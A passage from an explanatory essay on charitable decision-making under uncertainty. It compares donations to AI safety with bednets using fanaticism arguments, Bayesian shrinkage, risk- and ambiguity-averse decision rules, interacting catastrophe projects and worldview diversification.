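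Wilkinson's strongest arguments concern what else a donor must accept if they reject fanaticism. Suppose the donor judges each option by the total value of all history, including ancient Egypt, and is unsure how good life there was. Wilkinson shows that some kinds of uncertainty about Egypt make the risky option at least as likely as the safe one to reach any given total, and more likely to reach some. Almost any theory must then recommend the risky option, even if it would recommend the safe one with Egypt left out. A donor who rejects fanaticism might therefore need to study Egyptology before choosing a charity. The argument requires the donor's uncertainty about Egypt to give unusually high probabilities to extreme values, and Wilkinson concedes that people may know enough about Egypt to rule this out.

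According to *Summary: Against Anti-Fanaticism*, Greaves and MacAskill consider objections to fanaticism among the strongest arguments against strong longtermism. Eric Schwitzgebel rejects the demand for a consistent theory. In *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool* (2024), he argues that decision theory stops working when values are huge, and that people can sometimes set it aside without being irrational.

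A donor can choose between AI safety and bednets without settling this. Suppose a timid donor counts no outcome as worth more than some fixed number of lives. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, $1 million spent on AI safety lowers the chance of extinction by 1 in 100 million, while the same money spent on bednets saves 250 lives. AI safety still comes out ahead if the limit is above 25 billion lives, about three times today's population. A limit of a trillion lives would therefore favour AI safety and still stop the mugger, because Bostrom's reduction of 10⁻²⁰ would be worth only a hundred-millionth of a life.

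### Shrinking unreliable estimates

Karnofsky gave a different reason for distrusting the highest number in a 2011 essay for GiveWell. A donor knows something about charities before reading any estimate, for example that very few of them do thousands of times as much good as others. Bayesian statistics combines this prior belief with the new estimate and gives more weight to whichever is more precise. If both follow a normal distribution, the rule is

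adjusted estimate = prior average + w × (estimate − prior average)

where w = (prior spread)² ÷ ((prior spread)² + (error)²). The spread and the error are standard deviations.

In this invented example, a donor expects a good charity to save about 100 lives per $1 million, with a spread of 100. The AI safety estimate is the one for the hypothetical Project A.

| | Estimated lives saved per $1 million | Error | Weight on the estimate | Adjusted estimate |
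|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 8,200 | 2,000 | 0.25% | 120 |
| Bednets | 250 | 50 | 80% | 220 |

Before adjustment, the estimate for AI safety is 33 times the estimate for bednets, but afterwards it is well below it. The same rule also works against Pascal's mugger, whose claims become less reliable as they grow. If the error is always as large as the estimate, the rule reduces a claim of 1,000 lives to 109 and a claim of 10,000 to 101, so the mugger gains nothing by promising more.

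The result depends heavily on the shape of the prior. A normal distribution with a spread of 100 makes a charity that saves 8,200 lives practically impossible, whatever the evidence. Assuming that charities differ by multiples may be more realistic. Suppose they typically fall within a factor of three of 100 lives, and that the estimates are typically right to within a factor of ten for AI safety and 25% for bednets. Normal distributions for the logarithms then give adjusted expected values of about 370 lives for AI safety and 250 for bednets. The medians are almost equal, but AI safety has a longer tail of very good outcomes, which raises its average.

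Shrinkage is therefore a strong reason to distrust a 33-fold lead, but a weaker reason to reverse the ranking. Karnofsky himself made AI risk a priority at Open Philanthropy in 2016. Rethink Priorities has applied a similar method to forecasts and found that a Bayesian may give estimates less weight the further they reach into the future.

This argument does not tell a small donor to split a gift. In the first version, it sends the whole gift to bednets.

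### Aversion to risk and ambiguity

Saving 250 lives for certain has the same expected value as a 25% chance of saving 1,000, but many people prefer the certainty. The philosopher Lara Buchak's theory of risk-weighted expected utility allows for this preference by giving better outcomes less weight than their probabilities. In a simple version that squares the probability, a 40% chance of saving 1,000 lives counts as 0.16 × 1,000, or 160 lives. A donor who follows this rule prefers to save 250 for certain, although the gamble saves 400 on average.

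How risk aversion affects the case for donating to AI safety depends on which risk the donor dislikes. A donor who most wants to avoid terrible outcomes for the world has an extra reason to prevent extinction, while one who most wants to avoid wasting money has a reason to choose bednets. A third attitude, ambiguity aversion, is a dislike of acting on poorly known probabilities.

In a 2023 study for Rethink Priorities, Laura Duffy tested these attitudes on hypothetical projects costing $100 million each. She counted benefits over the next 120 to 180 years only. Her twelve existential risk scenarios combine three main inputs:

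- a 20% or 90% chance that the project has any effect
- a 55% or 90% chance that the effect, if there is one, is good
- a reduction in risk, when the project works, that ranges from 0.5–5 basis points per $1 billion to 500–1,000

In the lowest scenario, $1 billion lowers the risk by about 0.2 basis points on average, twice Greaves and MacAskill's assumption. Scenario 7 averages 7.2 basis points, close to the 8.3 that Impact List's figure implies. Duffy considered scenarios 10 to 12 implausible because they assume far larger reductions than most researchers do.

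The table counts how many of the twelve score above the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bednets, and how many score below zero.

| Decision rule | Scenarios that beat bednets | Scenarios worse than doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 11 | 0 |
| Dislike of making no difference or doing harm, risk-weighted formula | 2 | 8 |
| The same dislike, weighted-linear formula | 5 | 7 |
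| Change in risk counts in itself, mild ambiguity aversion | 10 | 0 |
| Change in risk counts in itself, stronger ambiguity aversion | 8 | 4 |
| Dislike of the worst outcomes for the world | 9 | 0 |
| Dislike of the worst outcomes, stronger ambiguity aversion | 5 | 4 |

Under the risk-weighted formula, even a low aversion to making no difference leaves only scenarios 10 and 11 ahead of bednets. The seven scenarios that have a 45% chance of doing harm if they have any effect become worse than doing nothing under either formula. The eighth negative score, for scenario 7, is doubtful because Duffy writes that projects with a 90% chance of a good effect stay positive.

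The next rule is more favourable to donations that reduce catastrophic risk because a gift counts as beneficial if it lowers the probability of a catastrophe, even if none would have happened without it. A donor who accepts this rule can dislike risk and still prefer these donations to bednets in most of the scenarios.

In Duffy's summary table, switching from plain expected value to a rule that reflects dislike of the worst outcomes removes most of the score of every existential risk scenario but hardly changes the score for bednets. This contradicts her claim that this dislike makes existential risk work more attractive relative to the alternatives.

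The study's inputs are largely judgements, and it assumes that every project does some good on average. A risk-averse donor can still use the results to judge projects, because a low chance of backfiring helps a project keep its ranking more than a large possible benefit does. But the study compares whole causes, not mixed portfolios, so it cannot show that dividing the money is best.

Aversion to making no difference is also hard to defend when many people give. If each of a thousand donors refuses to fund a project because their own share will probably achieve nothing, the project gets no money, even if all of them want it to go ahead. Citizens who don't vote because one vote rarely matters have the same problem.

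### When projects affect each other

The economists Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck showed in 2015 that a society facing several catastrophes cannot separately evaluate the projects to avert them. Doing all of the projects could be a mistake even though each one might pass a cost-benefit test.

Suppose a society would give up a third of its consumption, permanently, to remove either of two dangers, and that removing each one costs 30%. Both projects pass on their own. In Martin and Pindyck's model, the benefits add up while the costs multiply. With risk aversion of 2, a willingness to pay w gives a benefit of w ÷ (1 − w), which is 0.5 here. Welfare, measured as an equivalent level of consumption, is then

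(1 + sum of the benefits) × share of consumption left

| Dangers removed | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 × 1 | 1.00 |
| One | 1.5 × 0.7 | 1.05 |
| Both | 2 × 0.7 × 0.7 | 0.98 |

Society should remove only one of the two dangers. Removing both leaves people worse off than removing neither, because the first project makes them poorer, so they feel the cost of the second more.

This matters for proposals as large as Jones's, in which a country spends several per cent of GDP on AI safety, because the government would have to reconsider what it could afford for climate or pandemics. But a $1 million gift is about a hundred-millionth of the world's yearly output, so it barely changes what society can spend elsewhere. A small donor can therefore treat everyone else's projects as fixed and compare causes by what an extra dollar would achieve in each.

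Rethink Priorities points out that AI alignment is worth much less if a nuclear war is coming anyway, and more if alignment would help prevent one. Small donors should also include this interaction in their estimates for each cause, but it gives them no reason to fund both.

### Worldview diversification

Large funders have a better reason to spread their money. Karnofsky set out worldview diversification for Open Philanthropy in 2016. A worldview here is a set of moral and empirical beliefs that leads to particular priorities. One might give great weight to future generations, another might count only people alive now, and a third might include animals. Open Philanthropy sets aside money for each worldview it finds plausible, then looks for the best projects by that worldview's standards.

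Giving each worldview its own budget prevents the one with the highest claimed stakes from receiving all the money. The usual alternative is to average the worldviews, weighting each by how likely it is to be right. But if a donor gives longtermism a 1% chance, and thinks 10²⁴ lives are at stake if it is true, longtermism will determine almost the whole average. Beckstead and Thomas prove a more general version of this problem. If donors handle moral uncertainty by maximising expected utility, giving any credence to a reckless theory makes them reckless. A theory is reckless if, for any certain good, it ranks a tiny chance of some large enough payoff higher.

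Spreading donations also lets a donor give weight to moral views that don't add up benefits. Under contractualism, for instance, a donor must be able to justify their choice to each person affected. Rethink Priorities argues that contractualism favours the most reliable global health programmes over work on existential risk, even if the existential risk work has higher expected value.

The drawback is that the shares given to each worldview are partly arbitrary. If half the money goes to longtermist projects, a longtermist can object that this ignores how much more is at stake in the future, while someone who rejects longtermism can object that half the money is wasted. Nobody has a formula that both would accept, so a fund has to set the shares by judgement. It also has to move money if it runs out of good projects under one worldview.

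Diminishing returns are a simpler reason for a large fund to diversify, and they apply even if the fund only wants to maximise expected value. In an invented example, AI safety has $1 billion and food resilience has $500 million. The next $1 million does 0.003 units of good in AI safety (3 ÷ 1,000) and 0.002 in food resilience (1 ÷ 500), and each figure is inversely proportional to its field's funding.

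| Budget | To AI safety | To food resilience |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $10,000 | 0 |
| $500 million | $500 million | 0 |
| $1 billion | $875 million | $125 million |

An extra dollar does more good in AI safety than in food resilience until AI safety has received another $500 million. After that, the larger fund divides its money so that the next dollar does the same good in both fields. The donor with $10,000 gives far too little to reach that point. If they gave half to food resilience, that half would do a third less good than it would in AI safety.

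A small donor who is unsure about ethics can still give to one cause, because other people already fund the alternatives and one gift barely changes the overall division of money. If a thousand donors share the same doubts, and each picks one cause at random with odds that match their confidence in it, their combined donations will be divided roughly as a single large fund would have divided them. Giving to one cause also leaves a donor more time to investigate the charities in it.

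This reasoning doesn't apply to every donor. Someone who feels a duty to help people in poverty doesn't fulfil it when a stranger buys bednets, and someone who badly wants to have saved at least one life may stop giving unless some of their money goes to a reliable programme. Alexander wrote in 2015 that he gave less than a third of his donations to charities concerned with existential risk. He admitted that he couldn't justify the split, and called it "a sanity-preserving exception".
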